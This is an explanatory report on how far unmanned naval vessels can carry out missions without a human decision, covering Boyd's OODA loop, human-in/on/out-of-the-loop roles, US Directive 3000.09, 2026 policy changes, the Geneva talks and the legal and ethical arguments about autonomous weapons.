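# Human roles in the OODA loop of unmanned naval vessels: which missions can be fully delegated and which require a human decision

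## Unmanned naval vessels and the steps of a decision to use force

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails with no crew aboard, steered remotely by a person or by its own software. Navies use USVs to watch the sea, carry missiles and ram enemy ships with explosives. A person ashore may approve every shot, the software may find a target and fire with nobody watching, or the arrangement may fall somewhere in between. How much a navy can delegate depends on the mission, and a common view divides missions into those a machine can largely carry out alone and those that need a human decision. Testing that view requires some knowledge of the vessels and of terms that come mostly from air combat and research on automation.

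### The vessels in late 2026

The simplest armed type is the explosive boat, which makes one trip and detonates against its target. Ukraine sank at least eight Russian warships with sea drones in 2023 and 2024, according to Defense One's *Why the US can't copy Ukraine's robot navy* (2026). Rear Admiral Doug Sasse, the US Navy's assessment chief, attributed part of that success to geography, because the Black Sea is small, its shores offer cover, and a boat does not have to travel far to reach its target. In the Pacific, the same boat might be under observation for the whole crossing.

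Other small craft mainly carry sensors. The US Navy's Task Force 59 tested one of these, the Saildrone, in the Persian Gulf, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels as Sensors in U.S. Naval Operations*. But a vessel's size does not reliably indicate its purpose. The Corsair, a 24-foot boat from the American firm Saronic, carries about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles, and WorkBoat's *Saronic awarded 392 million navy contract* lists uses from surveillance to strike. In April 2026 a US admiral still described the sea drones in the Middle East as aids to awareness, not attackers. By August, MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats* reported that one Corsair had rescued two US Army helicopter pilots from Iranian waters and that three more had taken part in an attack on a pier at Bandar Abbas.

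Medium and large unmanned vessels sail from a pier, while small craft can launch from a warship's deck. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) explains that the US Navy wants the larger vessels to work alongside crewed ships as extra missile magazines and sensor platforms. This would spread the fleet's weapons across more ships, so that losing one ship would not mean losing too many weapons. The payload comes in shipping containers. *All About the Navy's MUSV* (Collins, 2026) gives the requirement for the medium class as at least two 40-foot containers. The Navy can swap their contents to suit the mission, so the same ship could listen for radar signals on one voyage and carry missiles on the next.

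The best-known medium vessel is Seahawk, a 145-ton trimaran built by the contractor Leidos. In October 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that it was sailing with the carrier strike group of the USS Theodore Roosevelt. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that no carrier group had previously deployed with an unmanned vessel too large to stow aboard another ship, and that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* puts the departure in late September and gives the destination as the Middle East. Leidos delivered Seahawk in 2021 without weapons, to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not released its present payload. Cao told his audience to "Imagine having more guns out there", which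 is good evidence that the Navy wants more guns at sea but weak evidence that Seahawk now carries any.

Seahawk's publicly reported autonomous functions are limited to seamanship. It navigates, avoids collisions, steers around restricted areas and switches to a backup radio path when the main one fails. In tests, it also reached its waypoints without GPS. Its older sister ship, Sea Hunter, sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. These claims about both vessels come from Leidos, as reported in ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*. Another unmanned ship, Ranger, test-fired an SM-6 missile in 2021, according to the same article. The launch showed that an unmanned vessel can fire a large missile, but it did not establish whether a person or a machine would pick the target.

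In September 2026 the Navy followed these prototypes with a production order for 30 medium vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic, at an average of $40 million apiece, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026). The first are due before the end of fiscal year 2027. The programme began in March 2026, when the Navy replaced an earlier scheme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, with a marketplace for such ships and asked for vessels able to cover 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tons on deck. In November the official in charge promised all 30 by the end of 2028, according to Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs*. That date warrants some caution. The Navy has worked on robotic vessels for decades, but GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found limited success in turning the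 research into programmes.

The sea trials for the order assessed, among other things, whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, obey the international rules against collision and complete a long voyage. A good navigator has these skills, but a decision to use force also requires others, and it helps to break that decision into steps.

### Boyd's loop and the four stages of automation

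John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, based his account of how people decide in a fight partly on the air combat of the 1950s. He divided the process into four parts: observe, orient, decide and act, hence "OODA loop". Observing means taking in information from the eyes or sensors. Orienting means working out what an object is, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Deciding means choosing a course of action, and acting means carrying it out.

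The OODA process is a loop because the result of each action becomes the next thing to observe. *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (2026) adds that the stages overlap and have no sharp borders. If a patrol boat fires a warning shot at an unidentified vessel, that vessel may turn away, speed up or do nothing, and each reaction changes what the first observation meant. Because each action changes the situation, a side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already passed. Officers call this getting "inside" an enemy's loop. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Unmanned* bases its case for unmanned systems largely on their promise to speed up every part of the process.

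Orienting deserves more attention than it usually gets. A radar return supplies a position, a course and a speed, but a fishing boat and an attacker can share all three. Telling them apart depends on experience and expectation, which can be wrong. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that an enemy who corrupts observation or orientation can cause a disastrous decision without interfering with the decision step itself. An officer who must approve each shot can therefore still approve an attack on the wrong ship if that ship has been mislabelled.

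Boyd was describing how people make decisions. The standard tool for dividing work between people and machines comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits any task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These functions line up with Boyd's four steps, and designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

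| Boyd's step | Stage of automation | A person does it | The vessel does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathering information | An operator points the camera and listens to the radio | Software steers the sensors and logs every contact |
| Orient | Analysing information | An analyst works out what each contact is | Software labels each contact and predicts its course |
| Decide | Choosing an action | A commander picks a response | Software picks a response from stored rules |
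| Act | Carrying it out | An operator steers the boat or fires the weapon | Steering or launch follows automatically |

Boyd's orientation is broader than "analysing information" because it takes in the whole background that a person brings to a scene, while "analysing information" is closer to what a computer does. The match is still good enough for tracing who does what on a vessel, and engineers have used it that way. *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008), on the control of drone swarms, describes an example task with one way of sharing authority at the observe stage, two each at orient and decide, and three at act. The controller has to choose one for every stage at every moment.

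A ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in the 1970s for undersea robots describes how far a single stage can be automated. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it proposes one action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At level 10, it acts and ignores the person.

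A US defence task force advised against rating a whole vessel with one number on an autonomy scale. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) quotes its objection that such scales suggest a machine runs at one level for an entire mission. A ship may cross an ocean on its own software and then wait for a person's permission to launch a missile. Calling that ship "70% autonomous" would not tell a commander or a lawyer which decisions require a person.

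The stages also depend on one another. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example, if software reduces 200 radar contacts in a crowded strait to three suspicious ones, the officer still makes the decision, but she chooses among the three contacts the software selected.

### In, on and out of the loop

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target, and three terms describe a person's role in it. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot engage until a person approves that specific engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and engages targets, and no person can intervene.

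Suppose an unmanned vessel armed with missiles is sailing ahead of a carrier. Its radar picks up a small craft 12 nautical miles away, heading for the carrier at 30 knots and broadcasting no identity. The day's orders are to stop any attacker before it comes within 4 nautical miles. The craft will cover the 8 miles to that limit in 16 minutes.

With an officer in the loop, the vessel's software tracks the craft, labels it a probable attack boat and proposes firing a missile. An officer aboard a destroyer sees the proposal on a screen, studies the camera picture, tries to reach the craft by radio, perhaps sends a helicopter, and then approves or refuses. If she does nothing, or if the link to the vessel fails, the vessel does not fire. It therefore depends on the link to use force, and the Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed and untested* describes this dependence as a considerable risk in a war where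 both sides jam communications.

If the same officer is on the loop, the software tracks and labels the craft exactly as before, but it fires when the craft reaches the 4-mile line unless she stops it. She has the same 16 minutes and the same camera, but if she hesitates or is busy with another contact, the software now launches the missile.

With nobody in or on the loop, the software fires at the 4-mile line and the officer learns of it afterwards. Observing and orienting may have been identical in all three cases, with the same sensors and the same label. The cases differ only in the officer's role between choosing and acting.

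These distinctions can become less clear when there is little time to act. A missile flying at 600 knots crosses the same 8 miles in 48 seconds. In that time, an officer on the loop must notice the warning, understand it, decide whether to trust it and press a button. She can formally intervene, but whether she can in practice depends on people and screens as much as on weapons. Either way, US policy counts a weapon that fires by itself under supervision as autonomous, according to the definition quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026).

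People can change the human's position in the decision loop during a mission. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes operators of search drones who let a drone track a person without asking first when its image recognition has proved accurate, and withdraw that permission in weather it was not trained for. A naval commander could do the same with a missile boat. Published accounts are often vague about the operator's role. In one American demonstration, a single operator directed three fast boats to swarm a target. MarineLink describes that operator as "either in-the-loop or on-the-loop", leaving unclear a distinction that matters greatly for an armed boat.

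Feldman and colleagues argue that if the software performs well, the pressure to rely on it will grow, and the person will move from deciding to supervising and end as a "killswitch operator" watching a system that is always on. They think only a treaty would prevent this. This is a forecast from 2019, not a finding, though the example, with its 48 seconds, shows where the pressure comes from.

Full delegation is a broader idea than being out of the loop. A mission is fully delegated when no human makes a decision between the order that starts it and its effect. The loop positions concern weapons, but a navy can also fully delegate a mission that involves none, such as one in which a vessel sails out, records and sorts radar signals, and sends home a report. A mission with an autonomous weapon aboard is not fully delegated if a commander has to approve the vessel's entry into the patrol area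 partway through, even if the weapon then fires without human intervention.

### Decisions made in advance

In the earlier example, the unmanned vessel fires on a small craft with nobody able to step in. The evening before, a commander had authorized it to fire within a marked area, for six hours, and only at fast craft that close on the carrier and broadcast no identity. She never saw this particular boat, but she had decided in advance to allow force against boats of its kind, and the vessel would not have launched the missile without that decision.

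Navies already decide in advance how some weapons will behave. On warships with Aegis, the American combat system that links radars to missiles, officers and senior enlisted sailors meet before each deployment as a doctrine review board. Feldman and colleagues report that the board reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate at sea. Landmines are an older, cruder example, and Lundgren and Wood note that the US definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to cover them. The person who lays a mine decides where it lies and roughly what will set it off, but not who will encounter it.

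The more narrowly a commander defines the target, area and duration of an attack in advance, the less the software has to decide. Suppose she launches two explosive boats, both human-out-of-the-loop, meaning that no person can intervene in the attack. She sends the first against one warship, photographed at its berth an hour earlier, and the second to roam several thousand square miles for a week and hit anything that resembles a warship. The first boat only has to reach the target she chose. For the second she has provided only a description, so the software must decide which vessels match it, in circumstances that may have changed since she wrote it. For example, a ferry may have changed its route, or a ceasefire may have begun on the third day.

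The claim that a mission "needs no human" may mean that the machine is capable of every step, that law and policy allow it to take every step, or only that a person made the decision days before the weapon arrived. Arguments about naval autonomy often shift between these meanings, even though the same boat on the same day can need a human in one sense and not in another.

### Seven missions and a proposed division

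Seven missions cover most of what navies ask, or might ask, of these vessels. In an attack on ships, the vessel finds an enemy ship and sinks or disables it, either by firing a missile or by ramming it while carrying explosives. In air and missile defence, it detects incoming aircraft, drones or missiles and shoots them down. In a strike, it fires at targets on land. In intelligence collection, it watches, listens and reports, and uses no weapon.

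A blockade closes an enemy's ports or coast to the ships of all nations, so the blockading force must stop vessels that try to pass, and it often boards them. A piracy patrol searches waters where armed robbers attack merchant ships and tries to deter or catch the robbers. An escort travels with other ships and protects them from approaching threats.

The common view to be tested here is that attack, air and missile defence, strike and intelligence collection can largely be delegated, while blockade, piracy patrol and escort need a human decision.

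Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who directs the Navy's surface warfare division, expressed a similar view in April 2026. After the destroyer USS Spruance had intercepted a ship running an American blockade, he told a conference, "You need manned platforms for that", Defense One reported. An older article from the U.S. Naval Institute favors unmanned vessels for two of the missions. It proposes remotely operated patrol vessels to escort convoys and protect them from pirates and seaborne terrorists, modeled on the aircraft that pilots in Nevada flew over Afghanistan. Trinque was talking about sailors on the spot, who can board another ship. The two positions are still closer than they look, because the article keeps a person on land controlling the escort and making its decisions.

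## Who may decide to fire: policy, law and the arguments behind them

A US Navy office that wants to arm an unmanned vessel, whether to hunt warships or to guard a convoy, must satisfy Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department replaced it in January 2023. In the guide *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, calls this the first major update. The directive's text does not require a human in the loop, although officials often describe it as if it did.

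### How the directive classifies weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This category includes systems that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank contacts, time the shot, and steer the missile in the last seconds, provided the operator chooses what to attack.

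The phrase "specific target group" matters a great deal at sea. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds four enemy missile boats leaving harbour together, and an officer orders an unmanned vessel to attack those four. The weapon is still semi-autonomous even if the vessel's software decides which missile goes to which boat, in what order and when. If she orders it to attack any missile boat of that class within 50 miles, the same missiles and software are an autonomous weapon, because she has named a type of ship rather than a particular group.

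A sensible reason to treat a flotilla as one selected target is that the officer has already decided that its vessels are lawful targets and worth attacking, and dividing the missiles among them does not change that judgment. But the four boats may scatter through a fishing fleet, or a merchant ship may sail between them.

The directive addresses part of this difficulty through its rule for "fire and forget" missiles, which look for their target after launch. Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view when it switches on. The missile's classification therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its design. Procedures that satisfy the definition in an empty ocean may not satisfy it in a crowded strait.

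The definition also does not limit how much time may pass between the officer's choice and the weapon acting on it. Another clause partly limits this by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get more input from an operator.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so a ship that carries only cameras and sonar needs no approval under it, however little its crew ashore has to do. It also does not apply to mines, although many of them would meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. An explosive boat that waits at a harbour mouth until a vessel comes near behaves much like a mine, and the directive's glossary does not distinguish between the two.

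### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than it may seem, because it concerns only what the design allows. It also names commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come from the officer who sends the vessel out, not only from someone watching a screen when it fires. "The use of force" may mean a whole operation, and the requirement does not mention each engagement.

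The directive also does not define "appropriate", so the phrase forbids very little on its own. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. In the department's defence, the phrase has to cover both a gun that must hit a missile within seconds and a boat that may spend days crossing a sea, and no single level of supervision suits both.

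More of the restraint comes from the routine clauses around it. Designers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The operator's screen must show which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. Whoever authorizes or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used.

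### The senior review and the weapons that skip it

An autonomous weapon that fits none of the directive's exemptions needs approval from senior Pentagon officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

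The reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that engagements stay within limits of time and place, that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, target set or expected countermeasures requires a new review. A boat approved to attack warships in the open Pacific would probably need one before it could seek targets among the tankers and dhows of the Persian Gulf. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

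Four kinds of weapon are exempt. Two are semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as a jammer aimed at a radar. The other two exemptions concern defence, and their exact wording matters for unmanned ships.

One covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack sends in more missiles or drones than the defenders can handle one by one. The weapon may defend an installation with people in it or a platform with people aboard. Defence of a platform may be "onboard and/or networked", so the weapon need not be on the ship it protects. An unmanned missile vessel sailing ahead of a carrier could qualify.

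The other exemption covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels", again against materiel targets. The 2012 directive had exempted only the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The newer clause omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it gives more latitude to a weapon protecting an uncrewed ship than to one protecting a crewed one. The drafters may not have intended that, but the flow chart at the end of the directive repeats the difference.

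| What the vessel does | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at a target an officer has approved | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks four particular ships an officer selected, in an order it chooses | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down missiles in a sudden attack on a crewed carrier; an officer can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones attacking the vessel itself; an officer can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
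| Does either of these with nobody able to step in | Autonomous | Yes |
| Searches an area and sinks any ship of a given class, watched or not | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jams an enemy ship's radar by itself | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

Harder cases do not fit clearly into any one row. One example is the small craft that closes on a carrier at 30 knots while an unmanned vessel prepares to fire and an officer watches. Sixteen minutes may or may not make the attack "time-critical". The craft is equipment, but any crew will probably die with it. The directive uses the definition of "materiel" in the department's dictionary and has no separate rule for equipment with people inside. The programme office has to record why it thinks a weapon falls under an exemption, so whether the exemption applies may depend on how that office interprets "materiel".

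A weapon that skips the review must still meet the directive's other requirements. Operators of an "operator-supervised" weapon must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon fails. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A vessel that keeps selecting targets after losing its link to its operators is therefore hard to classify as operator-supervised, and an enemy attacking a fleet with missiles is likely to jam the fleet's radios too.

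### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon. A navy office could propose a boat that roams for a week and sinks warships with no person able to intervene, and if the designers satisfied the reviewers, the boat could lawfully enter service under US policy. The directive sets out a review procedure and standards, so how strictly it limits weapons depends on who the reviewers are and how much they demand.

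In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive the military had never used autonomous functions without an operator in the loop. The claim is wrong in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the directive defines, regulates and in some cases fast-tracks weapons that engage without a person's approval. It is true only if the phrase means that some person activated the weapon and answers for it, a definition that would also cover a minefield.

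The Navy has adopted a stricter rule for one class of ship, the large unmanned surface vessel, which is meant to serve as an extra missile magazine. Navy budget documents rule out any engagement without the deliberate action of a remote human operator. The directive would allow such a ship to defend itself automatically while an officer watched. Under the budget language, it could not fire even in self-defense if the enemy cut its link to the operator.

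The rule's scope is less certain. It need not require a separate decision for each missile, since one deliberate action could presumably launch a salvo of eight. The Navy also wrote it for the large class, whereas the 30 vessels it ordered in September 2026 are medium ones. A budget document binds the Navy far less than a statute does, since the Navy can describe the ship differently the following year. The language is good evidence of what the Navy intended when it asked Congress for the money, but weaker evidence of what a commander will have in five years.

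### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at, without announcing the change. The main public source is Bloomberg's account, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may even require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them.

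The passage is about the future and does not give permission to field such weapons, which still have to pass through Directive 3000.09. But doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask industry to build. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be accurate today, depending on what counts as AI and as critical, but it is a poor description of the future the doctrine anticipates.

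President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum gave the defense secretary ("secretary of war" in the text) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that.

The memorandum only hints at what the update should contain. AI systems must respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable for their obligations at every level. The systems must also be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An officer on the loop can do that, and the definition does not require her to approve a shot beforehand. The memorandum generally favors faster adoption, since its opening paragraphs blame earlier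 administrations for bureaucracy that slowed it.

The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so even a published directive might not contain the whole policy.

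Outside experts disagreed about how much needed to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Michael Horowitz, the former official tasked with updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. He said he was not very worried about a revision, because the military wants reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more good by writing the human role into law.

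The Senate's defence bill, as it stood in June, would partly do that. It would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. But as NOTUS pointed out, the senators took that phrase from the Pentagon, which had not defined it, and did not define it themselves. Such a law would be harder to repeal than a directive, but no clearer.

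The Pentagon also moved against restraints set by companies. Early in 2026 it began requiring suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers cannot set limits, more depends on the law and on the Pentagon's own rules.

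There is mixed evidence on how well the department follows its own rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the answers are not encouraging, because the directive relies on the same principles and itself requires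 monitoring of weapons in service.

### Other governments and the Geneva talks

The wording of American policy is not unusually permissive. Britain's Ministry of Defence, whose rules bind the Royal Navy, committed itself in 2022 to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits placed on the weapon beforehand. Turkey told a UN meeting, according to a UN transcript, that references to control and human judgment in the expert group's report created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. All three governments allow the human decision to come before the vessel finds its target, and on paper they differ mostly in vocabulary.

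The meeting was part of long-running talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states would refrain from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis published by EJIL: Talk!, says the group adopted a final text on 4 September 2026 and asks in its subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement".

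According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text adopted at the talks in Geneva still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which would have given naval engineers something to test. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the text is non-binding and that the United States had sought flexibility over how states exercise human judgment.

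The treaty's parties then held a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts may recommend what legal form the accord should take, including a binding protocol.

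About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Navies can therefore expect no new treaty rule from this forum before 2028, and quite possibly none after that.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might also restrict unmanned ships less than the campaign against "killer robots" suggests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A missile that searches for a frigate's radar signature targets an object, although some 200 people may be aboard. If the missile were predictable enough, it would probably be restricted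 rather than prohibited.

### The case for a human decision

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and much of the case for keeping a person in the decision to fire is based on it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments this requires.

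Distinction is the easiest part to automate. Few other things look or sound like a destroyer under way in the open ocean, and software may recognize one as well as a tired lookout does. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. It is harder to automate because there is no fixed scale for comparing the two.

If a passenger ferry is half a mile from an enemy supply ship, software might estimate how many passengers a stray missile would kill. But the military value of sinking the supply ship depends on whether the enemy fleet is short of fuel, whether it plans to sail tomorrow and whether talks have begun, and the unmanned vessel's sensors can detect very little of that. The duty to take precautions raises a similar problem, because an attacker who learns that a target is not what it seemed must call off the attack,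 and the vessel must be able to detect the mistake.

The usual reply is that a commander can make these judgments beforehand, as long as she keeps the vessel away from civilian traffic and the mission short enough that the target's value will not change much. This reply is good under those conditions but much weaker in a busy strait or on a long patrol, where she would have to foresee too much. The legal argument therefore supports requiring a human decision at some point, but a late decision only when the facts are likely to change after an early one.

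The ICRC's concern about unpredictability bears on the same point. In its statement to the Geneva conference, the ICRC observed that a bullet has a distinct and predictable path, while an autonomous weapon may not. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander cannot weigh the harm in advance if she cannot roughly estimate what harm the weapon might do.

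Critics fear that if an unmanned vessel sank a cruise ship by mistake, blame would be divided among so many people that nobody would be held responsible. A court could not punish the vessel. The programmer would not have chosen the target, the commander would not have foreseen the error, and the three officials who approved the weapon would have seen only test results. The Pentagon says the human operator and the chain of command remain responsible, and the directive and NSPM-11 support this position.

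That answer assigns responsibility without showing that it is deserved. Punishing an officer for an error she could neither foresee nor prevent is unfair, but excusing her leaves the responsibility gap open. The best solution is to blame her for the earlier choice to deploy the weapon, which was reckless if she did not understand how it would behave. This works only if she had the training and test data to understand it, so the loss of "predictability" and "traceability" from the September text is a substantive change.

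Supporters of the dignity argument hold that a decision to kill should come from someone who understands what a life is and could decline to take one. They also hold that a machine that matches a person to a pattern treats that person as a thing even when the match is correct, so the argument does not depend on error rates. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate bill's provisions, made this argument to NOTUS, saying, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm."

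The argument is harder to defend at sea, where torpedoes and mines, which cannot recognize a human being, have killed sailors for well over a century. An officer who fires at a radar symbol 100 miles away does not see the people she kills either. Anyone who accepts those weapons has to explain why software makes a difference. The argument does not apply to a weapon that shoots down an incoming missile. It is strongest at close range, where a person might notice that men in a boat have raised their hands or that men in the water need rescue.

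Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, criticizes the comparison behind most of these arguments. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare the machine with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he has decided to do. He says decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, because people in danger see what they expect to see, and fear, anger and exhaustion distort how they respond. If real soldiers judge distinction and proportionality badly, a machine that is far from perfect could still do better, and requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

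Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied that Heller compares flawed humans with an idealized machine. People choose the training images, write the labels and set the threshold at which a contact becomes a target, so their errors enter the software before the vessel sails. Unlike a tired officer's single mistake, an error caused by a bad label recurs on every vessel that carries the software. Schwarz and Renic also worry about how systematic killing affects the people who run it. When people handle targets as entries in a process, they are less likely to feel the hesitation that sometimes stops a person from firing.

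Heller is right that machines must be compared with real human decision-makers, including the officer with 48 seconds to judge a missile track. But his evidence is about human error, so it cannot show that a particular machine makes fewer errors at a particular task. Showing that requires trials of the system in the waters where it will operate, and navies publish few such trials.

A mistaken US strike on a girls' school during the war in Iran counts against confidence in both human judgment and automation. NOTUS attributes the error to reportedly outdated data that labelled the school a military facility. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but human approval did not protect against the wrong label. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine shows them, makes such errors harder to catch. The same data would not have led an autonomous weapon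 to hold fire either.

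## What a vessel must sense and interpret in each mission

A target at sea usually first appears as a dot on a radar screen. Sailors use the word "contact" for anything a sensor picks up, and a USV or its supervisors must work out what a contact is before acting on it. Some missions require much more of this work than others.

### Five questions about a contact

Suppose a USV patrolling the Gulf of Oman picks up a dot 8 kilometres away, moving at 14 knots. Depending on the mission, it may need answers to as many as five questions, which get harder roughly in this order:

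1. Is something there, or did the radar catch a wave crest or a rain squall?
2. What type is it: a tanker, a trawler, a missile boat?
3. Which ship is it, by name, owner and flag?
4. What does it intend?
5. What is its legal status: an enemy warship, a neutral merchant ship, a fishing boat that the law protects?

A ship's presence, type and identity are physical facts that a good enough sensor can usually establish from close by. Intent exists only in the minds of the crew and their commanders, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour. Legal status can depend on cargo, contracts and orders, which no sensor on another ship can read.

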